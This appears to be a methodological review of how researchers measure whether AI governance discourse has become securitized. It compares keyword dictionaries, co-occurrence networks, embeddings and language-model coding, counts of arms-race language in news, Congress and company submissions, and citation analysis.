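One of the classifications shows why a second coder is useful. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat-based because it names extinction, conveys urgency and puts AI beside nuclear war. Another coder could call it risk-based, since it calls for mitigating a risk, names no adversary and proposes no exceptional measure. In describing their method, they mention neither a second coder nor a figure for agreement between coders,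 so readers can't tell how many of the classifications are this debatable.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so most of the texts were bound to contain some security language. The study can compare how institutions framed AI when they discussed these themes, but it can't show how common those framings are among all texts about AI, or whether they became more common.

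### Why "security" is a poor keyword

Hand coding is slow, and the simplest substitute is a dictionary, a list of words that a program counts. Anyone can repeat the count and see which words produced it. Counting the word "security" would pick up publications about protecting computer networks and keeping medical records private, as well as those about defending a country.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, by Paulo Carvão of Harvard and three colleagues, shows how misleading the word "security" can be. They searched 91 policies for words that distinguish each kind of AI policy. The distinctive words of "safety and security" policies included "security", "risk" and "incident", while those of national security policies were "export", "control" and "country". A search for "security" would therefore tend to find the first group, including rules on reporting malfunctions, and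 could miss a law restricting chip sales.

Chinese sources are even harder to classify because *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". A search for the word would return papers on reliable software as well as papers on foreign spies. In English translations, the results would depend on which word each translator chose.

Guo and Zhang dealt with ambiguous words by studying which other words appear near them. They took official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and counted two terms as occurring together when both fell inside a moving 15-word window. They then compared how often each pair occurred together with how often it would if the words were scattered at random. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means that the terms always appear together. They built a network for each jurisdiction from the stronger links and calculated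 what share of the other terms each term was connected to.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *ānquán* (0.286) |
| Terms most closely associated with "safety" or *ānquán* | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. In their interpretation, European officials treat AI as a product to certify, Americans treat it as an engineering system to make reliable, and Chinese officials treat it as part of maintaining social order.

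The European result is based on more text than the American one. In the European collection, "health" appeared in 975 windows, 715 of which also contained "safety". In the American collection, "robustness" and "reliability" each appeared in only 15 windows, which is the count a single mention produces when a 15-word window advances one word at a time. Their association scores are high because each word's one apparent mention happened to be near "safety". This measure often exaggerates the importance of rare words, and requiring a minimum number of mentions would guard against that.

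The method would suit research publications if the collections were large enough. An analyst could build a network for each year and see whether "safety" moved away from "robustness" and "fairness" and toward "adversary" and "China". Guo and Zhang pooled their three years of data, so their results don't show a trend.

A word can also change its meaning partway through a series. In the OpenAI study, Wilfley and colleagues grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted them by year. "Policy" appeared 143 times in web articles in 2017, 11 times in 2021 and 122 times in 2024. Most of the early mentions used the term from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues discovered this by looking at the phrases around the word, such as "policy gradient". The counts alone could mislead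 an analyst into thinking that OpenAI lost interest in public policy and then returned to it.

Even a search for precise keywords can include many irrelevant results. Bloomberg Government searched the American defence department's budget request for 2022 for AI terms and counted $10 billion for AI research and development, according to AI Index. The department's own figure was $874 million. The keyword total may include the whole cost of projects in which AI is a small component. Similarly, if a single keyword were enough to classify a publication, a 100-page report on farming with one paragraph about Chinese drones would count as a security publication.

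A better dictionary would use phrases such as "national security", "foreign adversary" and "export controls", require several of them in a text, and ignore "data security". The analyst would then read a random sample of the texts it selected and another of those it rejected. The second sample is needed to estimate how many relevant texts the dictionary missed.

### Topic models, embeddings and language models

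Topic modelling groups texts or phrases without a word list, and the analyst then names the groups. This can reveal themes that nobody anticipated, but the groups follow subject matter more than framing. When Wilfley and colleagues used a program to group phrases from OpenAI's texts by meaning, the groups included "Public Data & Security Controls" and "Security & Adversarial Robustness". In both names, "security" refers to technical protections. A topic model would probably also put a calm report on chip exports and an alarmed one in the same group.

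Carvão and colleagues wanted scores for categories chosen in advance. They wrote 31 definitions covering five policy goals, six of them for national security. Each national security item has a weight:

- defence and military uses of AI, 20%
- protection of critical infrastructure, 20%
- export controls and technological sovereignty, 15%
- foreign influence and espionage, 15%
- cyber defence, 15%
- coordination among security agencies and allies, 15%

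They divided each policy into overlapping 200-word passages and ran the passages and definitions through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A policy's score on each item comes from the passage that best matches that item's definition.

As a check, they scored the 91 policies, which they had already sorted into the five categories, drawing on interviews with 24 experts. For 73 of the 91, the highest score was in the expected category. This is encouraging, but they had partly based the definitions on these same policies, so the test was easier than one on unfamiliar texts.

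The method performed worst at separating national security from safety, the distinction that matters most here. The 20 policies in the "safety and security" category averaged 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety. Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as real because protecting an AI system from hackers serves both goals. That view is reasonable for describing laws, but the method would be a misleading measure of securitization, because a field that moved from studying discrimination to studying safety tests would appear to have moved toward national security.

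They then applied the method to 883 American policy documents from CSET's AGORA database and had two commercial language models classify the same documents. The three sets of results were broadly similar for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mainly in whether documents were classified under safety or national security. The team spot-checked its classifications against AGORA's tags. Spot checks can catch major mistakes, but they don't provide the error rates an analyst would need to correct a trend.

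The scores also don't reflect what a policy does about its subject. A law that forbids autonomous weapons could score as high on defence as one that funds them. Applied to research, the method would give similar scores to a paper defending export controls and a paper attacking them.

Language models can follow a codebook more directly. An analyst gives the model the human coders' rules and asks for a label and the passage that justifies it. The analyst can then code frame and stance for thousands of texts, which a dictionary can't do. However, different models can give very different answers. Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same instructions and asked them to score the AI provisions of an American defence authorisation act. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the provisions 38.75 out of 100 for national security, Gemini 3 Pro gave them 71.3, and the embedding method gave them 60.21.

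The instructions imitated what a busy policy analyst might write, and more careful instructions might have narrowed the gap. Newer models may also agree more closely. Still, an analyst should use one fixed version of one model for the whole period. If one model coded the publications from 2019 to 2024 and another coded those from 2025, the switch could look like a sudden change in the field.

### Correcting for the program's mistakes

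Whatever the method, the analyst needs to compare the program's labels with those of trained coders to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of security texts that the program identifies, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves out.

Take a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It finds 80% of the security texts and also wrongly labels 10% of everything else as security:

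> reported share = 0.80 × true share + 0.10 × (1 − true share)

Rearranged, this gives the true share:

> true share = (reported share − 0.10) ÷ 0.70

Suppose the program reports that security rose from 15% of publications to 30%. The formula corrects these figures to about 7% and 29%, which means the true share roughly quadrupled while the reported share doubled. The program mislabels a tenth of the texts on other subjects as "security", so it would report 10% even for a field with no security research. Many of the "security" texts in the first year were mistakes because nearly all the texts that year were about other subjects.

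The error rates are themselves estimates. If specificity were 87%, the true share would have risen from about 3% to 25%, and if it were 93%, from about 11% to 32%. The rise is between 20 and 23 percentage points in both cases, but the share grew more than eightfold in the first and about threefold in the second. When the starting share is small, saying that security research "tripled" or "increased eightfold" is therefore much less reliable than giving the change in percentage points.

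The formula assumes that the program's error rates stay the same throughout the period. Suppose security's true share stays at 20% and sensitivity at 80%, but specificity falls from 95% to 85% because papers on other subjects start to discuss data security more. The reported share then rises from 20% to 28%. A correction based on one overall specificity figure would not remove this false trend. The analyst needs hand-coded samples from the beginning, middle and end of the period to detect the change in specificity.

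### How much of the evidence is about research

Few existing classification studies include research, and even fewer measure change. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* uses securitization theory to guide a discourse analysis of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025. It identifies three ways of presenting AI: as an opportunity, as a risk and as something to control. These patterns describe all the documents together, not the academic texts separately.

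| Study | Texts | Research among them | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells | 25 American texts | Expert statements and an essay | Not measured |
| Guo and Zhang | Official EU, American and Chinese texts | None | Not measured |
| *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* | 91 policies, then 883 more documents | None | Not measured |
| *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* | 44 documents | Some academic texts | Not reported by year |
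| Wilfley and colleagues | 424 web articles and 180 publications | One company's publications | Word counts, 2015–2025 |
| Stanford HAI | Policy papers from 55 American organisations | Yes, mostly from think tanks and universities | Topics by year, without frames |

The OpenAI study has the longest series, but "security" is not among the nine keywords whose yearly counts it highlights. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" in web articles rose from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024, and mentions of "risk" from 12 to 386. These are raw counts, so part of the increase may come from OpenAI publishing more or longer articles.

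No published study appears to have coded the frames of think-tank publications on AI over several years. The AI Index comes closest, since it sorted policy papers by topic in successive editions. International affairs and international security ranked fourth among primary topics in 2021 and tied for sixth in 2022. The combined category of privacy, safety and security fell from first to fourth. Neither change suggests a turn toward security in 2022, though a topic's rank can fall because others grew faster.

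The series has other weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked 36 organisations, including CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The next two editions tracked 55, so the 2021 edition's topics are not comparable with later ones. The comparison between 2021 and 2022 avoids this problem, but it ends just as ChatGPT appeared, before most of the period critics have in mind. Coders could first label the papers that the AI Index collected for 2018 to 2022 by frame, then collect the same organisations' papers from 2023 onward.

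## Counting arms-race language

Race language presents AI development as a contest between states or companies. Examples are "arms race", "supremacy" and "Sputnik moment", which refers to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Critics often cite such language as a symptom of securitization, and it looks easy to count. The most thorough counts come from CSET, itself a security-oriented centre, but they cover news articles rather than research and end in 2020.

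### Choosing the terms and the distance

Researchers measuring arms-race language start with a list of terms and count a term only if it appears near a mention of AI. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), CSET's second study of the subject, searched American news sources for terms such as "Sputnik", "foreign adversary", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

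Twenty characters is about three or four words. The rule catches "AI arms race" but misses "the arms race between the United States and China over AI", where 42 characters separate the two terms. A limit of 50 characters would catch that phrase, but it would also catch "AI software helped historians study the nuclear arms race", which is not about rivalry over AI. The best distance depends on the wording of the texts under study, so an analyst should try several on a hand-coded sample.

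The terms also cause errors by matching unrelated uses. An "AI competition" may be a contest for student programmers. The word "race" on its own is especially risky in governance research, because many papers discuss AI and racial discrimination. Even "arms race" does not always refer to competition between states or AI developers. Schneier on Security (2026) applies it to academic journals that receive large numbers of AI-generated papers and use AI to help review them. The Oxford Internet Institute writes about an "LLM arms race" (LLM stands for large language model), in which the spread of AI-generated text drives the development of tools to detect it.

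Once the false matches are gone, the coder still has to record who is competing and for what.

| Kind of rivalry | Who competes, and for what | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Military | States, for better weapons and armed forces | "The two navies are in an AI arms race" |
| Economic | States, for growth, technology and influence | "Europe is losing the AI race to America" |
| Company | Developers, for customers, staff or the first release | "The AI rivalry between the two labs is intensifying" |

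CSET counted all three as one "competition" frame. This makes its totals hard to use as evidence of securitization, because competition between two companies for engineers is not a national security matter. Companies made up about 56% of the organisations mentioned in articles with the competition frame, the American government 17% and foreign governments 1%. Google was mentioned most often. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that later studies separate rivalry between states from competition for talent among companies.

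A text can belong in more than one row, and some races fit none of the rows. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two AI races with China. He described the first, for commercial dominance, as a contest for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The second, which he called a race of humanity against time, concerned the danger of losing control of superintelligent AI. A coder who recorded only "United States against China" would miss his warning about a danger both countries share.

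### What writers used the frame for

CSET's first study, *Mainframes* (2020), went beyond counting. CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in three outlets: the news agency Reuters, the defence publication *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It then classified each use of the competition frame by purpose:

- Motivation: the writer or speaker wants to change the status quo, as in "Congress must double research spending or lose the AI race".
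- Explanation: the writer describes the state of the world, as in "American and Chinese firms are competing for AI engineers".
- Critique: the writer attacks the frame, as in "talk of an AI arms race makes everyone less safe".

(The examples are invented.) Explanation was the most common purpose, but a growing share of articles used the frame for motivation or critique. This combined rise could mean more calls to win a race, more attacks on the idea of one, or both. Motivation and critique were also more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion and analysis, than in Reuters. Adding an opinion magazine halfway through a series could therefore increase their share even if no publication changed how it used the frame.

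In the United States, the people most often associated with motivating uses came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments featured most. This is evidence about companies and officials, although researchers also write for the press. In 2018, *Foreign Affairs* published "Beyond the AI Arms Race" by Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, and *Defense One* published Elsa Kania's "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race." Both articles question the arms-race frame while using its words.

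The number of articles that used the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET concluded that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated and diverse. That may be true, but a large increase in articles about routine product announcements would also have lowered the share.

### More uses, but a similar share

For *Contending Frames*, CSET widened the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 sources, published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI and 1,702 used the competition frame. The frame appeared in 728 articles in 2020, 43% of the nine-year total.

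That sounds like an explosion of race language in a single year. But the 728 uses made up only 1.3% of the AI articles published in 2020, which implies a total of about 56,000 AI articles that year (728 ÷ 0.013). Subtracting 2020 from the totals gives the figures for the earlier years:

| Period | Uses of the competition frame | Articles mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | 974 | about 69,600 | 1.4% |
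| 2020 | 728 | about 56,000 | 1.3% |
| 2012–2020 | 1,702 | 125,567 | 1.4% |

The year 2020 accounts for 43% of the uses of race language because about 45% of the AI articles appeared that year. An AI article was roughly as likely to use race language in 2020 as in the earlier years combined.

The trend here also depends on the baseline year. Imbrie and colleagues report that the competition frame's share was higher in 2020 than in 2012, but that it had fallen from its 2015 peak and then levelled out. They also suggest that outlets for general readers had "converged" around this frame. That is a strong word, since nearly 99% of the AI articles in 2020 did not use the frame, though it was the most common of the four they compared (the others concerned killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush).

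The mix of sources also affects the share. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 28% of the AI articles and 380 of the 1,702 uses. That is about one use per 100 of its AI articles, compared with about three per 100 in *Forbes* and the *New York Times*. If press releases became a larger part of the database, the overall share would fall even if journalists used the language as often as before. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in the database's sources, though they report that their main conclusions held when they checked the effect of outlets that appeared only in 2020. The database also lacked the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

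As a check, they read 250 AI articles in which the search had found no frame, and judged that six did contain one. That is only 2.4%, but the search found no frame in more than 122,000 articles. At that rate it missed about 2,900 articles with one of the four frames, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. With only six misses in the sample, the real number could be from about 1,000 to 6,000. The totals are therefore probably far too low, but the trend would still hold if the search missed the same proportion of uses each year.

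### When critics count as users

Counting phrases doesn't distinguish writers who want to win a race from those who want to prevent one. This is a minor problem in news reports but a serious one in AI governance research, where many papers criticize the race.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied race rhetoric from inside the field. They finished the paper in November 2017, before CSET existed. They observed that the rhetoric was spreading and that it partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced ambitions to lead. They examined the dangers of the rhetoric itself and those of an actual race, such as the incentive to cut corners, and discussed how the research community could respond.

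Under CSET's rules, the title *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* would count as a use of the competition frame, because "strategic advantage" is on the term list and appears ten characters after "AI". The paper warns about race language, but an analyst relying on the count would record it as an early example of that language spreading. Every later paper that cited it would contain the phrase in its reference list, so the analyst should remove those lists before counting. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, which suggests that researchers were open to its criticism.

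Many later titles would cause the same error. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists six scholarly works that challenge the arms-race narrative, all with "race" in their titles, including "Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory" and "Ending the AI Race". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes a section on averting the race.

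Quotations inflate the count further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that contains the word "race" five times but calls the story of a race between the United States and China largely a fiction. Counting each document once would reduce this inflation.

Short extracts can also mislead a human coder. Quaranto begins an article on alternatives to the arms race by saying that the race "is afoot and must be won", and only then attributes this view to national security elites. A coder given only the opening words would classify them as motivation.

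Some researchers use "race" as a technical term. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an "AI arms race" between development teams, each of which can improve its chance of finishing first by neglecting safety. They found that more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about one another's progress could all increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by GovAI, models states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are very hostile, a laggard that is close behind is willing to compromise on safety. Papers like these explain how a race would work without urging anyone to win it. *Racing to the precipice* also predates CSET, so the field already used some race language before the shift that critics describe.

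Explanatory work can still take the race for granted. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, examines how competition between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence may affect international stability. Its contributors disagree about whether the race itself is the greatest danger, and they propose new forms of governance. A coder could reasonably classify the collection as explanation, but reading it could still make people more convinced that a race is under way.

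The effect on a trend could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that race language appears in 10% of a field's papers in 2018 and 20% in 2025:

| Purpose | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4% | 4% |
| Explanation | 4% | 6% |
| Critique | 2% | 10% |
| All uses | 10% | 20% |

If race language doubled while the share of papers urging someone to win the race stayed the same, the increase would still be evidence that researchers were paying more attention to rivalry between great powers. It would support the claim that the field's topics had shifted toward security, but not the claim that researchers had adopted an arms-race frame.

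### Security centres that warned against the race

An organisation's mission is a poor predictor of its race language. In *Mainframes*, CSET wrote that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" about which uses of AI deserve priority. It warned that belief in a race could lead great powers to neglect safety and could make cooperation harder. In the same passage, it called American leadership in strategic areas of AI an important objective. A measure of race language would detect CSET's rejection of the arms-race metaphor but miss that it still treated one state's interests as the starting point for policy.

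Publications from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another security-oriented centre, also varied. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) opened by predicting an AI arms race, but then described many overlapping races instead of a single contest between the United States and China. Seven months later, *Killer Apps* (2019) called the arms-race narrative a mistaken view of AI's risks that created new risks.

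### Company submissions to the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Companies' replies are among the best evidence of how they use race language. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes and interprets selected passages from several of them, without a codebook or a count. OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030", Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and Anthropic supported the government's effort to strengthen America's "dominance". Amazon linked national security to open markets and technological dynamism.

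None of these phrases contains the word "race". A search like CSET's would catch Google's "AI competition" but could easily miss OpenAI's "overtake", which is at least as adversarial. Abiri's close reading also finds that OpenAI and Google used national security to argue that federal policy should override state AI laws, and that Anthropic called for the removal of barriers to rapid deployment. These are motivating uses, though the companies did not all draw the same conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic asked for stronger export controls, while Meta argued that controls on openly available models would help China.

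Some of the language came from the government's request. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the executive order behind the plan had already promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Google quoted that goal in its submission and welcomed it. An analyst could separate wording repeated from the government from the companies' usual language by comparing their replies to other consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) assembled 2,664 substantive comments on federal AI consultations for a different purpose, and these could supply some of the material.

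Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, instructed a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign up to two of six "worldviews" to each of the consultation's 10,068 responses. After discarding 485 that were off-topic or too vague, they had 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from a broad "civil society" group.

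The label closest to race language was "National Security Hawk". The model was instructed to apply it to comments that emphasized American leadership in international competition, including those about a global AI race, export controls or economic sovereignty. A dry proposal on chip licences could receive the label without using any race language. The instructions also listed "compete with China" and "maintain global dominance" as typical phrases of a different worldview, "Accelerationist". Neither label's total is therefore a count of race language. Carvão and colleagues published their data, so another team could code the submissions for race language separately.

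The consultation also included researchers, but the civil society category combines them with private individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo. Carvão and colleagues conclude that civil society groups rejected national security as the dominant way to think about AI governance. They base this on a close reading of selected submissions, including those from eleven academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks. CSET, RAND and CNAS were not among the eleven, and including them might have changed the conclusion.

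Another analysis supports that suspicion. In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations and sort them by topic. Compared with other organisations, think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls, and academic institutions on basic science and infrastructure. "Security" here included protecting AI models from theft, and a recommendation on export controls need not mention a race. Still, the difference is a good reason to report universities and think tanks separately.

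An analyst should also code the original submissions, because summaries can add race language. Just Security, a law and policy site, used the phrase "the AI race against China" when summarizing the views of CSET, CNAS and the Center for Democracy and Technology on open-source models. The phrase may be the summarizer's own.

### Congress

Race language is now routine in Congress. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (April 2026) quotes Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, who worried at a January hearing that talk of winning the race with China had become "commonplace". Senator Ted Cruz was already warning in 2016 about ceding AI leadership to China and Russia.

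Members of Congress use the same arms-race language to support very different policies. Republicans have used it to argue for lighter regulation, more coal power and waivers of environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to criticize the Trump administration for letting some chips go to China, and Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, used it to support a bill to require location checks on certain chips. A coder should therefore record both the phrase and the policy the speaker supports.

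Roll Call collected examples but did not count how often members used the phrase, so its article can't show how quickly the language spread. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) more systematically analyzes six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It identifies common themes and the interests behind them, but it does not measure race language over time. A count of hearing transcripts would need to separate legislators from witnesses, and company witnesses from researchers. Otherwise, a chairman who opened every hearing with the same slogan could make it look as though expert testimony had changed.

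### What is known about researchers

No published study appears to have counted arms-race language in AI governance papers or think-tank reports through 2025 or 2026. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) observes that large-scale studies of how people talk about AI are scarce.

The closest comparison between academics and other groups comes from Stone (2024), *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk on how people discussed AI in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Stone analysed a sample of about 300,000 words, much of it from committee meetings. Industry speakers consistently used the race metaphor, while academics and advocates used a wide mix of metaphors, including war, journeys, buildings and ecosystems.

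This is modest evidence that academics had not adopted industry's race language by 2024. But it is a single snapshot, the academics were not necessarily governance researchers, and people may use different language in a committee room than in a paper. Stone's race category also covers much more than an arms race. It includes "leading the pack" in adopting AI, and a comment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that testing should happen at regular checkpoints while companies race to be first.

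*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, is still the best evidence on published research. Writers in the review tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, and many use "technology race" or "technological arms race" instead. Scholars accept that a wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. A dictionary containing "arms race" would therefore count some of the writers who are most careful about the term. The review covers only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, where the subject is likely to come up, and does not track the language by year.

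To test whether researchers picked up race language from companies and Congress, a study would need dated publications from the same researchers. It would also need to count the passages that use race language to motivate the work separately from those that explain or criticize it.

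## Reading citation patterns

References are better evidence than vocabulary of what authors have read, because an author can borrow from security scholarship without using its terms, or write "arms race" without having read any of it. Unlike word counts, references could help show whether AI governance researchers draw on security scholarship, and whether defence ministries, intelligence committees and security-oriented centres draw on AI governance research. If only the second were happening, security institutions would be consulting the field without the field itself having changed.

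### Three ways to link papers

This example uses three invented papers. *Deterrence* (2015) is security scholarship. *Audits* (2019), about inspecting AI developers, cites *Deterrence*. *Treaty* (2025), about an international agreement on AI, cites both.

- Direct citation links a paper to each work in its reference list. *Audits* has one such link, to *Deterrence*, and *Treaty* has two.
- Co-citation links two works that a later paper cites together. *Deterrence* and *Audits* are co-cited because *Treaty* cites both.
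- Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work. *Audits* and *Treaty* are coupled because both cite *Deterrence*.

Only direct citation shows who drew on whom. Coupling is useful for new papers because a paper's reference list is complete when it is published, while co-citations take years to accumulate. If governance papers became more closely coupled with papers in security journals, the two groups would be citing more of the same sources, even if they never cited each other.

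Co-citation can show which older works a field treats as its foundations. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) used it and found three works from 1995, 2004 and 2015 at the centre of the network, all about trust in organisations or automation. Mapping AI governance research the same way for successive periods could show whether works on deterrence or arms control had moved toward the centre. Co-citation can also be measured between journals, as *An investigation into the scientific landscape* (2024) did for research on chatbots in education.

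### Networks of safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the largest network study of neighbouring fields, measured co-authorship instead of citations. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They labelled papers and authors by their mix of safety and ethics keywords.

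Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. Pairing specialists from the two communities at random would give about 50%, so the divide is real. But the 83.1% seems to describe only these specialists. The percentages that Roytburg and Miller report for each community match a calculation that leaves out authors with mixed records, who made up 51% of the network.

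Another of their results shows why a network study needs a comparison with chance. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random. Most of the concentration arises because some authors have many collaborators, whatever they work on. A study of links between governance and security researchers could easily mistake the same pattern for the influence of a few security experts.

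Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they considered them a noisy and imperfect sign of intellectual influence. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science doctoral students of co-authorship in 200 hand-picked papers, avoids them for similar reasons. It is hard to adjust for a paper's age in a field of preprints and forum posts, and a citation can express approval or disagreement. The students found that fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but that this group made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how much they connected others. In a study of institutions, a few researchers with posts at both a university and a security-oriented centre could similarly account for much of the apparent collaboration between those institutions.

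These studies also classify governance research differently. Roytburg and Miller list "AI governance" and "AI regulation" among their ethics keywords, and "AI arms race" and "AI weaponization" among their safety keywords. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the text of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and classified papers from RAND and GovAI as safety. A GovAI paper on regulation could therefore count as ethics in one study and safety in the other. Neither study has a category for national security, so neither could detect a shift toward it.

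The label "safety" is also applied inconsistently. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) relabelled 4,317 papers from Roytburg and Miller's dataset. It largely agreed with their ethics labels but classed only 27.3% of their "safety" papers as safety. In Silva and Oduro's own collection of 69,290 conference papers, safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Their definition of safety combines weapons misuse with aligning and interpreting AI systems, so this growth does not by itself show securitization.

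Keyword maps, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, can't show which authors drew on which literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) can't show this either. It mapped the terms in peer-reviewed safety research and found one group of terms about cybersecurity.

### What Overton can and cannot show

Overton is a database of documents written mainly for or by policymakers, drawn from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental organisations. It records the documents' references to research and to other policy documents, so it is the obvious place to look for security bodies citing governance research. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents Overton held as of June 2025.

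| Publisher | Documents citing any research | Documents citing any policy document |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Think tanks | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| All publishers | 7.7% | 10.6% |

Overton detects no references in most government documents. A defence ministry could rely heavily on a GovAI report without Overton recording a citation, so a lack of citations from ministries is weak evidence that they ignore the field. Murat and colleagues also found that documents on conflict, war and peace were more likely to cite other policy documents than research, so counting only references to journal articles would miss much of what security bodies cite.

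In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) found enough links to research for citation analysis in some subjects. Their examples included health, economics, social care and the environment, but not security. Even in a well-covered subject, policy documents cite few papers. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) reports that they cite nearly 5% of climate papers. At that rate, policy documents would have cited about 30 papers in a sample of 600 on AI governance, and security bodies probably only a handful.

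Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study AI policy. They found that AI policy documents had increased substantially since 2018 and mostly cited research from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They studied where the science behind AI policy comes from, which is a different question from whether security bodies use governance research.

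Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations. Only 0.71% of papers published since 2015 were cited directly by one of these bodies, but 93.3% were connected to one through a chain of citations. Tracing a governance paper to a military report through several other papers therefore shows very little, because nearly all papers have indirect connections of this kind.

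The same study suggests that citations partly measure an author's prominence. Asatani and colleagues matched climate papers by the most policy-influential scientists with papers by others on nearly identical subjects. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. If security bodies mostly cited a few well-known AI researchers, those researchers' reputations or contacts might explain the citations more than their subjects do.

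The best template for a study of securitization is *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, which used direct citations to measure whether American think tanks increasingly cite organisations that share their ideology, and found that left-leaning ones did. The same method could test whether AI governance researchers increasingly cite security bodies, if organisations were classified by whether they are security-oriented instead of by ideology. The study treats RAND as one of the non-ideological organisations that both sides cite, especially in work that draws on science, so frequent citations of RAND may reflect that general role rather than an interest in security.

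No published study appears to have used citations to test whether AI governance research has moved toward security literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* shows that some governance authors draw on work about deterrence and arms control, but it does not show how common this is or whether it has increased.

### Comparing use with availability

Authors may cite more security work simply because there is more of it. To allow for this, divide security's share of the references by its share of the relevant literature that authors could have cited:

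> use-to-availability ratio = security's share of references ÷ security's share of available literature

A ratio of 1 means that authors cite security sources about as often as they would if they picked references from the relevant literature at random. These numbers are invented:

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security's share of references | 10% | 20% |
| Security's share of available literature | 10% | 25% |
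| Ratio | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Security work's share of references doubled, but its share of the literature grew even faster. Relative to the amount of security work available, authors therefore became less inclined to cite it.

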